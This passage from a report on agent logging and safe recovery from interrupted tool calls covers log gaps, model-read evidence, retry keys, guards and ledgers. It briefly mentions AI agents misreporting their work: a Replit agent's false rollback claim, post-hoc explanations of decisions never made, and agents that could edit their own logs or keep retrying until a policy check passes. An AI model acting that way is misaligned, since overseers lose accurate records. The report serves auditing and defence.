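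At startup, OpenClaw deletes separate log files that are more than 24 hours old. If an agent crashes on Friday evening and someone restarts it on Monday to find out what happened, the restart can delete the log of the crash. An investigator should therefore copy the log files before restarting the agent. Transcripts last longer, because when a user deletes a session, OpenClaw renames the transcript instead of deleting it.

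Some labels in the transcript are also easy to misread. OpenClaw records why each model reply ended, and the value "stop" doesn't mean that a user pressed stop. When the main agent delegates a task to a helper, the helper's transcript can label the instruction as coming from the user, though no person wrote it.

The study also found gaps that matching can't fill. OpenClaw doesn't save the full text that the model received at each step, and its memory and settings may change before anyone investigates. Gruber and Hilgert examined one version of a fast-changing program on one operating system, so the file locations may differ elsewhere.

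### Correct answers without evidence

Matching identifiers is tedious, so an investigator may give the job to a language model. *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings* (Yun, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models keep to the evidence when doing this. The 64 test cases came from saved runs of agents in a simulated bank. The researchers had told the agents to list, before each action, the inputs they relied on, using labels such as "in-3".

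In one case, an agent reads a bill, sends money to the account number on it and cites "in-3". The label probably refers to the bill, since the account number appears there. But only a table linking labels to records can establish that. In symbols, the records that an investigator can report as cited are

J = H ∩ {m(b) : b ∈ B}

Here *H* is the set of earlier records that contain the account number, *B* is the set of labels the agent cited, and *m* is the table that links each label to a record. If the table is missing and neither set is empty, the investigator can't work out *J* and should say so.

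Two models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 4.6, read the logs with and without the table. In 28 of the 64 cases, the answer depended on it:

| Reader | Table supplied? | Supported answer | Correctly declined to answer | Unsupported claim | Unsupported claims that happened to be right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luna | No | 0 | 7 | 21 | 12 |
| Luna | Yes | 21 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Sonnet | No | 0 | 2 | 26 | 22 |
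| Sonnet | Yes | 24 | 0 | 4 | 0 |

In all 64 cases without the table, Sonnet still found every record containing the value. It then guessed which record the label meant, and was usually right.

A test that checks only whether answers are right would miss most of this problem. Across all 64 cases, adding the table increased the number of Sonnet's answers that matched the full record only slightly, from 46 to 49, but increased the number that the supplied evidence justified, including justified refusals to answer, from 26 to 49. Asking a second model doesn't solve the problem either, because both readers gave the same correct but unsupported answer in 11 cases. A simple program that searched for the value and looked up the labels made no mistakes, with or without the table.

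Yun and colleagues removed the tables themselves, so their results don't show how often real logs lack them, and they didn't study interrupted actions. But a reader could make the same kind of guess about ticket 8421. Suppose the log shows a dispatched request, and the service has a ticket with the same title from a few seconds later. A reader would naturally assume that the request created the ticket, and would often be right. If a colleague opened that ticket by hand, however, the agent's request may still be in progress, and a second ticket may appear later.

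### What a transcript shows about the model

If a transcript ends with the ticket call, a timeout and no second attempt, it doesn't establish that the model was being cautious. The model may have decided that repeating the call was too risky. But someone may have stopped the run before the model could respond, or the model may have tried again and the harness failed to save the second call.

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) observes that traces rarely show retries, fallbacks and approvals as identifiable stages. In one of its examples, an agent's email fails a policy check, the agent rewrites it, and a person approves the new version. If the log contains only the email that was sent, nobody can tell whether the agent's first attempt was acceptable or the agent kept trying until one passed. The paper also warns that nobody can tell from a measure of how many stages a log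 covers alone whether a missing stage never happened or wasn't recorded.

Misreading why runs ended can distort a model's measured repeat rate. In a hypothetical set of 100 runs, each with one interrupted call, the model repeats the call without checking in 30 runs and finishes without repeating it in 50. The other 20 reach the harness's step limit before the model has made a choice. Counting those 20 runs as cautious gives a repeat rate of 30%, while leaving them out gives 37.5%. If they had continued, the rate could have been anywhere from 30% to 50%. An evaluator needs to know why each run ended to calculate this range.

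Even with a perfect log, a single run is weak evidence of how a model usually behaves. Gruber and Hilgert found that OpenClaw, given the same request for a reminder, could create a scheduled job in one run and edit a file of periodic tasks in another. Rerunning an incident can't replace the original record, because the model may act differently and the investigator may be unable to reconstruct the text the model received.

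The agent's own explanation doesn't fill this gap. When someone asks why it didn't open a second ticket, the model writes a new answer based on the history it now has. If that history omits a user's stop, the model may describe a careful decision that it never made. Its reasoning from during the run is closer to the event, but some providers release only a summary of it. Gruber and Hilgert also cite research showing that models often leave out of their reasoning the cues that shaped their answers. An explanation can therefore suggest where to look, but an investigator should check it against the logs, as the Replit agent's false claim about rollbacks showed.

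### The minimum record

Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) reviewed 90 studies in *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* and concluded that detailed logs do not necessarily provide sufficient evidence. Nian and colleagues prove that if a rule depends on a field that none of the relevant entries contains, nobody can determine from the log whether the agent followed the rule, however many events the log holds. For example, a log without approvals can't show whether the agent had permission to open the ticket.

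Six entries would separate most of the cases above:

| Entry | What it should contain | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Dispatch | The call's identifier, its arguments, and a separate line for every request sent | Did the model or a client library send the second request? |
| Acknowledgement | The service's reply, or a statement that none arrived | Did the harness ever learn the outcome? |
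| Effect identifier | The ticket number, linked to the request that created it | Is ticket 8421 the result of this call? |
| Saved result | The tool's output, or a stand-in clearly marked as one | Did this answer come from the tool? |
| End of the run | Who or what ended it, and why | Did the model choose to stop? |
| Text shown to the model | The exact wording, including errors and instructions | What could the model have known when it chose? |

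What the logs can establish also depends on where the harness records these entries. Wang and colleagues distinguish logging inside the agent's software from logging at the boundary where requests leave it. A logger inside the software may record the model's single call but omit the copies that a client library sends. A logger at the boundary can count every request, but it may not record why the run ended.

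The entries also need protection, because an agent that can edit its own log can remove the evidence of a mistake. Nian and colleagues rank four options from weakest to strongest: no protection, logs that accept only additions, logs that cryptographically link each entry to the one before it, and signed entries that an outsider can verify.

This record makes the transcript that ends in a timeout easier to interpret. If the model chose not to retry, the end-of-run entry shows that the model ended the run itself, and the saved text shows any instruction from the harness to check first. If a user stopped the run, the entry shows that instead. If there is no end-of-run entry, the process probably crashed or the harness lost part of the record, so the missing retry is not evidence that the model was being cautious.

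For the agent that crashed after step 17, the harness's log would still show only that the call was dispatched. An investigator would have to get the ticket number from the service, which can link the ticket to the call only if the harness sent an identifier and the service kept it. Without that link, an investigator who finds ticket 8421 should report it as a probable match.

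## Which safeguards make recovery safe, and what do they cost?

If the 1,200-dollar renewal times out, some safeguards help the agent find out whether the charge went through. Others make a second request harmless or reverse a charge that should not have happened. None works for every fault, and some slow the agent down or leave the renewal unfinished when they break.

### What retries do on their own

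Sah and colleagues measured the damage that an ordinary retry loop does. UndoBench runs every task twice from the same starting conditions, once with a fault and once without. A model that can't renew a subscription on a good day will also fail when the network drops a reply, so the main measure counts only tasks that the agent completed without the fault:

recovery rate = P(success with the fault | success without it)

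The main study covered 12 workflows, including renewals, wire transfers and database changes, in 2,880 pairs of runs. In every faulted run, the service carried out the action but the reply never arrived. Two small Llama models, with 3 and 8 billion parameters, succeeded in 83.54% of the fault-free runs. In the pairs where the fault-free run succeeded, the models recovered from the fault only 46.72% of the time.

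These figures combine three recovery methods built into the harness. The simplest resent a failed call up to three times, and 53.33% of its runs produced a duplicate. The models did not choose this policy, so the rate reflects the retry loop more than their judgement. The same loop produced duplicates in 65.62% of runs with Gemini 3.8 Flash and 51.25% with GLM-5.2, so using a newer commercial model did not solve the problem.

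Automatic retries also harm models that would otherwise have been careful. In Limbo, Li found that hidden retries cut the share of episodes in which every required action happened exactly once from 72% to 50%. Yet the episodes looked more efficient, because the average number of tool calls fell from 8.7 to 6.6 and the average simulated time fell from 1.7 minutes to 0.7. A company that tracked only speed and completed tasks might conclude that the retries were helping.

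Whether a retry does harm depends on when the fault occurs. Sah and colleagues tested this on four workflows that a fault could interrupt partway, using Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2. The table shows the recovery rate for each method:

| Recovery method | Fault before the change began | Fault partway through | Reply lost after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retry | 77.2% | 0% | 43.1% |
| Retry with a key | 77.4% | 0% | 46.0% |
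| Retry with a local journal of past calls | 76.7% | 0% | 45.6% |
| Check before retrying | 76.9% | 25.9% | 75.0% |

If the interruption comes before the change begins, there is nothing to duplicate, so the extra safeguards add almost no benefit. When it came partway through, only the check helped, and only in one workflow. There, the check showed that a new version of a cloud service was already running, so the agent moved traffic to it without deploying it again.

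In the other three workflows, the check either missed the damage or could not repair it. A half-finished file upload did not appear in the storage service's normal query, a database had only some of its new tables, and a leftover lock file blocked Git. To recover from the last two, an agent needs both a way to see the problem and permission to create the missing tables or remove the lock.

### Checking before a retry

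*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* puts the check in a wrapper around the tool. After an ambiguous error, the wrapper waits briefly and queries the service. If the intended result is there, the wrapper reports success to the model. If the result is missing, it resends the request once with the same key. If the query is inconclusive, it does not resend.

The check has to cover the whole result. In one of the two test tasks, the agent records an invoice, and a fault can leave a row in the table with some fields empty. A check limited to whether the row exists would count this as success.

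When faults were most frequent, the wrapper cut the share of runs with a duplicate from 72% to 20% in a task that sends a customer a welcome message, and from 76% to 20% in the invoice task. The success rate in the welcome-message task rose from 64% to 100%. The reductions in duplicates were smaller when faults were rarer. Mansoor and colleagues call these reductions significant in every setting, but their table gives p-values of 0.0502 and 0.0622 for two of the six settings, just above the usual threshold of 0.05.

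The comparison also favors the wrapper. All 300 runs used one model, Gemini Flash-Lite, and the baseline prompt instructed it to retry without checking and to leave out keys. Without those instructions, a model might have checked before retrying.

Li's results suggest that many would. He added a similar wrapper to four models that already chose their own response. The share of episodes with every action done exactly once went from 79% to 78% for GPT-6 Sol, from 74% to 73% for Gemini 3.8 Flash and from 59% to 62% for MAI-Code 1.1 Flash, and stayed at 77% for Claude Opus 5.5. A compulsory check adds little when the model already makes it.

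The retry can be the weaker part of the wrapper. In a separate experiment on the welcome-message task, an agent that checked and never retried succeeded in about 80% of runs and produced duplicates in about 20%. The full wrapper, which retried if the check found nothing, succeeded in about 72% and produced duplicates in about 28%. The experiment was too small to show that checking alone is better, but each retry creates another opportunity for a fault.

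UndoBench's results for checking need similar caution. With the Llama models, the method recovered every lost acknowledgement in the tasks they could otherwise do. But in seven of the 12 workflows, the checker had nothing to inspect, so it did not repeat the action. That counted as recovery because the action had always taken effect in this test. If the renewal request had never reached the service, not repeating it would have let the subscription lapse. Sah and colleagues added the method after seeing their main results, so it was not part of their planned comparison.

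### Waiting until the answer is reliable

Waiting before the check helps with requests that are still in flight, but Li's exploratory tests show how expensive it becomes when delays vary. In these tests, each request timed out and took effect between 40 seconds and two hours later:

| Safeguard | Every action exactly once | Average simulated time |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the model's own choices | 34% | 2.8 minutes |
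| Wait five minutes, then check | 67% | 6.1 minutes |
| Wait 15 minutes, then check | 71% | 14.3 minutes |
| Wait an hour, then check | 84% | 49.9 minutes |
| Keys on every write | 92% | 0.9 minutes |
| Keys on every write, with software that attaches them | 94% | 1.5 minutes |
| Wait exactly as long as the request needs | 99% | 19.5 minutes |

The last row is a theoretical best case because it uses information that no real client has. Even so, the average episode took nearly 20 minutes. An agent with keys could resend at once and finish faster than one without them.

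Waiting works well when the delay is short and known. With a fixed delay of 90 seconds, a two-minute limit beat keys attached by software, by 99% to 93%, but it took 3.8 simulated minutes instead of 1.5. The extra time hardly matters for a monthly renewal, but it might for an agent paging an engineer during an outage.

### Offering keys on every action

A key protects an action only if the service honours it, and UndoBench shows how much depends on this. Attaching keys to every change cut duplicates only from 53.33% of runs to 45.42%, a difference small enough that it could be due to chance. The result makes more sense workflow by workflow:

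- Three services recognised the keys, and none of them produced a duplicate. For subscription renewals, the duplicate rate fell from 60% to zero.
- Three others were safe without keys. For example, Git refuses to create a release tag that already exists.
- The remaining six ignored the keys and accounted for all 436 runs with a duplicate. In five of them, every run produced one.

Sah and colleagues then made all 12 services honour keys and repeated the test with Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2. The recovery rate rose from 33.20% to 97.24%, and none of the 960 faulted runs produced a duplicate. In 17 of the 21 remaining failures, the model provider returned an error or an unusable reply before the agent called any tool. In the other four, the service suppressed the duplicate, but the model then wrote an invalid call and failed to finish the task.

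Li ran the same experiment with models that could choose what to do. In Limbo's normal set-up, only two of the 11 kinds of write that create a new effect each time they run accept a key. When Li made every such write accept one, four models attached keys in 98% of faulted episodes without being told to, and the duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%.

Most of the remaining duplicates after a late commit came from agents that sent the first request without a key. Of the 56 resends that followed a first request without a key, 68% led to a duplicate. Li suggests that the harness choose one key for each intended action and replace any different key the model supplies on a retry.

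He also tested a *guard*, a layer of fewer than 200 lines between the agent and its tools. It attaches keys where the service accepts them. Before a repeat, it checks whether the earlier attempt went through, and it checks again after the service's documented lag. It also blocks repeats that nobody can verify and reports unknown outcomes to the model. Together, the guard and keys on every write raised exactly-once success to 99%.

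Without the extra keys, the guard mainly helped the weakest of the four models, MAI-Code 1.1 Flash, raising its exactly-once success from 59% to 76%. Claude Opus 5.5 stayed at 77%. With GPT-6 Sol, the guard worsened results on late commits. After receiving a message that the guard would check before any identical retry, the model escalated in 3% of these episodes instead of 12% and checked and resent in 88% instead of 59%. Duplicates rose from 50% to 71%. The guard could not detect requests in flight either, so the message may have given the model false confidence. Li recommends attaching keys silently, or warning about the uncertainty without promising to resolve it.

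Supplying keys takes the agent little work, but the service has to store each key with its result. Li's services also recognised repeats of unfinished requests, so a service with the weaker key check that Retinraj simulated would not match Li's results.

### A record written before the call

If the harness crashes after sending the renewal, the restarted agent may have no record of sending it. Under Joshi's rule for resuming, the harness logs any call with side effects before the tool starts, and logs each result before showing it to the user. After a crash, the harness closes the unfinished turn and marks the open call's outcome as unknown, so that the model checks before repeating the call. Joshi's tests on Crewroom confirmed both parts of the rule.

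Some stricter harnesses refuse new messages until a person acknowledges the lost turn. This suits payments better than web searches, because repeating a search does no harm and delaying it has no benefit.

The log also needs protection. Crewroom hands each entry to the operating system, so the entry survives if the harness crashes but may not survive a power cut. Forcing every entry onto the disk would protect it in both cases but take longer. Only one copy of the harness should write to a log at a time, or two agents may resume the same work. Joshi also warns that a marker left by an earlier crash can remain after a deliberate stop, so a restart may continue work the user had cancelled.

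Even an accurate log may not show an action's final outcome immediately after a restart. Joshi saw other harnesses leave a tool's process running after a crash, so the call finished later. A check made during the restart could miss that call's result, just as it would miss a payment still being processed.

The framework also determines which steps run again. Genkit reruns a restarted tool from the beginning, so a renewal tool that charges the card and then pauses to ask a manager about a discount will charge the card again when the manager answers. A key that stays the same after a restart prevents the second charge. In UndoBench, software computes each key from the task, the tool and its arguments, so a restarted process produces the same key for the same call.

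### Reconciling the record with the service

When a log shows an open renewal, the harness can either send it again or leave it open. Sending it again risks a duplicate. In UndoBench, a local journal recorded which calls the agent had made, but the harness could not query the services to find out what had happened, so it retried. This produced duplicates in 51.67% of runs, hardly fewer than the 53.33% with no journal. In a small scripted test on two workflows, Sah and colleagues added a query to the service, and all 40 cases recovered without a repeat.

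Xu tested what happens when the harness leaves the action open instead. His full system reserves an entry in a ledger before it sends a request, marks the entry as in flight, and uses a key that the target service honours. After a crash, it looks for a saved result and queries the service if there is none. If the service's records don't show whether the action happened, the action stays unresolved.

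Xu compared this system with three simpler ones and with versions that lacked one part. The counts come from different groups of faults, so the totals vary:

| Set-up | Repeated effects | Effects with no completed ledger entry | Outcome still ambiguous after a crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 0 of 200 | 0 of 170 | 0 of 100 |
| No reconciliation | 0 of 200 | 100 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
| No ledger | 0 of 300 | 170 of 170 | 0 of 100 |
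| Each simpler system | 117 of 200 | 100 of 100 | 34 of 100 |

The version without reconciliation never repeated an action, but whenever a crash came after the action had taken effect, it could not determine whether the action had happened. In the renewal case, the customer would pay only once, but nobody would know whether to send the receipt. Removing the ledger also caused no duplicates, since the service still detected repeats, but successful recoveries fell from 300 of 300 to 200 of 300.

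In a follow-up test with lost or delayed replies, the simpler systems repeated every alert and every ticket update but never a change to a case's state. The service accepted that change only if the case was still in its earlier state, so it rejected the second request. This kind of condition is a low-overhead alternative to a key when the action changes an existing record, but it does not stop an agent from sending the same email twice.

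No model decided what to do after a fault, because Xu recorded 96 model replies to 24 invented cases beforehand and replayed them in every set-up. The results therefore describe the software, not the models' judgement. The hundreds of trials reuse those few cases, and Xu built both the system and the service it called. In the reply-fault tests, the action had already taken effect before the reply was lost or delayed, so the perfect recovery scores do not show that reconciliation can handle a payment that goes through later.

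### What the full system costs

When nothing went wrong, Xu's full system ran at about one-seventh of the speed of the simplest system. It completed 3.0 operations per second on Windows, compared with 20.6 for the simplest, and 41.9 on Linux, compared with 318.8. A middle version, which kept a permanent record of permissions and an ordinary log, ran at about half the speed of the simplest system but produced just as many repeated effects.

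For a single agent, the slowdown may matter less than these ratios suggest. On Windows, the median operation took about 91 milliseconds longer. UndoBench's fault-free runs took 2.9 seconds on average, much of it probably spent waiting for the model, so an extra tenth of a second would be hard to notice. The slowest operations were a bigger problem, because the 95th percentile rose by about 1.3 seconds. The Windows tests also wrote to an external USB drive, which may have added to the delay. A company running thousands of agents would care more about the lower throughput, and could reserve the full procedure for payments and other actions that are harmful to repeat.

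Each action also needed about 10 kilobytes of extra storage, which is cheap for most companies. A more serious problem is that the full system does not mark an action as complete without a saved record. When Xu made the writes for these records fail, 75 of 100 actions stayed unresolved. In 25 trials across the study, the full system carried out the action exactly once but never marked it as finished, while the simplest system did both.

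Refusing to finish is sensible if someone will review the open payments that morning. If nobody will, a full disk could leave hundreds of customers charged but without receipts. Xu argues that designers should decide in advance whether the agent stops or continues in this situation.

### Undoing what went wrong

A harness can also let an action happen and reverse it later, or delay it until it won't need reversing. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues) describes a system that does both. The system labels each call with the stage of work it belongs to and tracks how far work on each resource has progressed. Where a service allows it, the system delays an effect until this progress shows that the effect is safe. It also keeps track of effects that have already left the system and runs compensating actions for them if the agent abandons the work.

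For example, the system could hold an email to a customer until the renewal succeeds. If it couldn't hold a card charge, it might refund the charge if a later step failed. Mohammadi and colleagues report that retrying work as a transaction improved task success in their fault tests, and that delaying effects kept competing pieces of work from interfering with each other.

Compensation can leave some of an action's effects in place. A refund returns the money, but the customer still sees two charges and may already have paid an overdraft fee. Two of UndoBench's 12 workflows, an urgent page to an engineer and a set of messages to other systems, cannot be undone, even by sending a correction afterwards.

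An agent also has to know which effect to reverse, so compensation works best after reconciliation. If the original renewal is still being processed when the agent issues a refund, the charge may appear after the refund and remain in place. If there are two charges, refunding both leaves the subscription unpaid. The refund itself can time out, but retrying it is harmless if the service rejects a second refund of the same charge.

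There is also less evidence on compensation than on keys. Compensating actions could in principle reverse nine of UndoBench's test workflows, but Sah and colleagues left that method out because nobody had defined those actions. Li counts a refunded duplicate as a duplicate, so his main results don't show how often agents clean up duplicates successfully.

### Better models or better interfaces?

Li's results by fault show when a company would gain more from a better model and when it would gain more from a better interface. The table gives the share of episodes with a duplicate, averaged over GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and MAI-Code 1.1 Flash:

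| Fault | Models alone | With the guard | With keys on every write | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply lost after the action | 9% | 0% | 4% | 0% |
| Server error after the action | 21% | 0% | 6% | 0% |
| Batch interrupted halfway | 25% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Request still in flight | 61% | 68% | 9% | 7% |
| Request delivered twice | 74% | 74% | 7% | 0% |

The case for better models is strongest in the top three rows, where the agent can look up what happened. Frontier models already duplicate almost no actions after a lost reply. A company can get much of the same benefit by adding a guard to a cheaper model, but someone has to write and maintain the check for each tool.

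GPT-6 Astra duplicated far fewer requests that were still in flight than Grok 4.7 did. But on a service without keys, even the best model can avoid the risk only by waiting, leaving the task open or asking a person. A more cautious model therefore reduces double charges but adds delay and staff time. A key avoids most of that trade-off because it lets the agent finish the renewal itself.

Better reasoning cannot prevent a double delivery, because it looks like an ordinary success. Li tested an imaginary client that saw every request in flight and knew whether each would succeed. The client still reached only 87% exactly-once success across all the faults, mainly because of double deliveries to services without keys.

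Better interfaces also help regardless of which harness a company uses. In each of four harnesses, GPT-5.6 Sol duplicated actions in 35% to 37% of the relevant episodes, but in none when every write had a key.

But a simple key may not be enough when an operation with several steps is interrupted. In UndoBench, keys on individual calls recovered none of the workflows that broke partway through. Limbo's keys did better because its database treats the whole batch as one request and resumes where it stopped. If an interface doesn't offer this, the agent must be able to work out which steps are missing and have permission to complete them.

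Companies also can't add keys to services they don't control. If the payment provider ignores keys and gives no limit on how long a charge can take, even a better model can't safely repeat the 1,200-dollar charge until the provider confirms what happened to the first attempt. The model can only recognise the danger sooner and write a clearer request for help.
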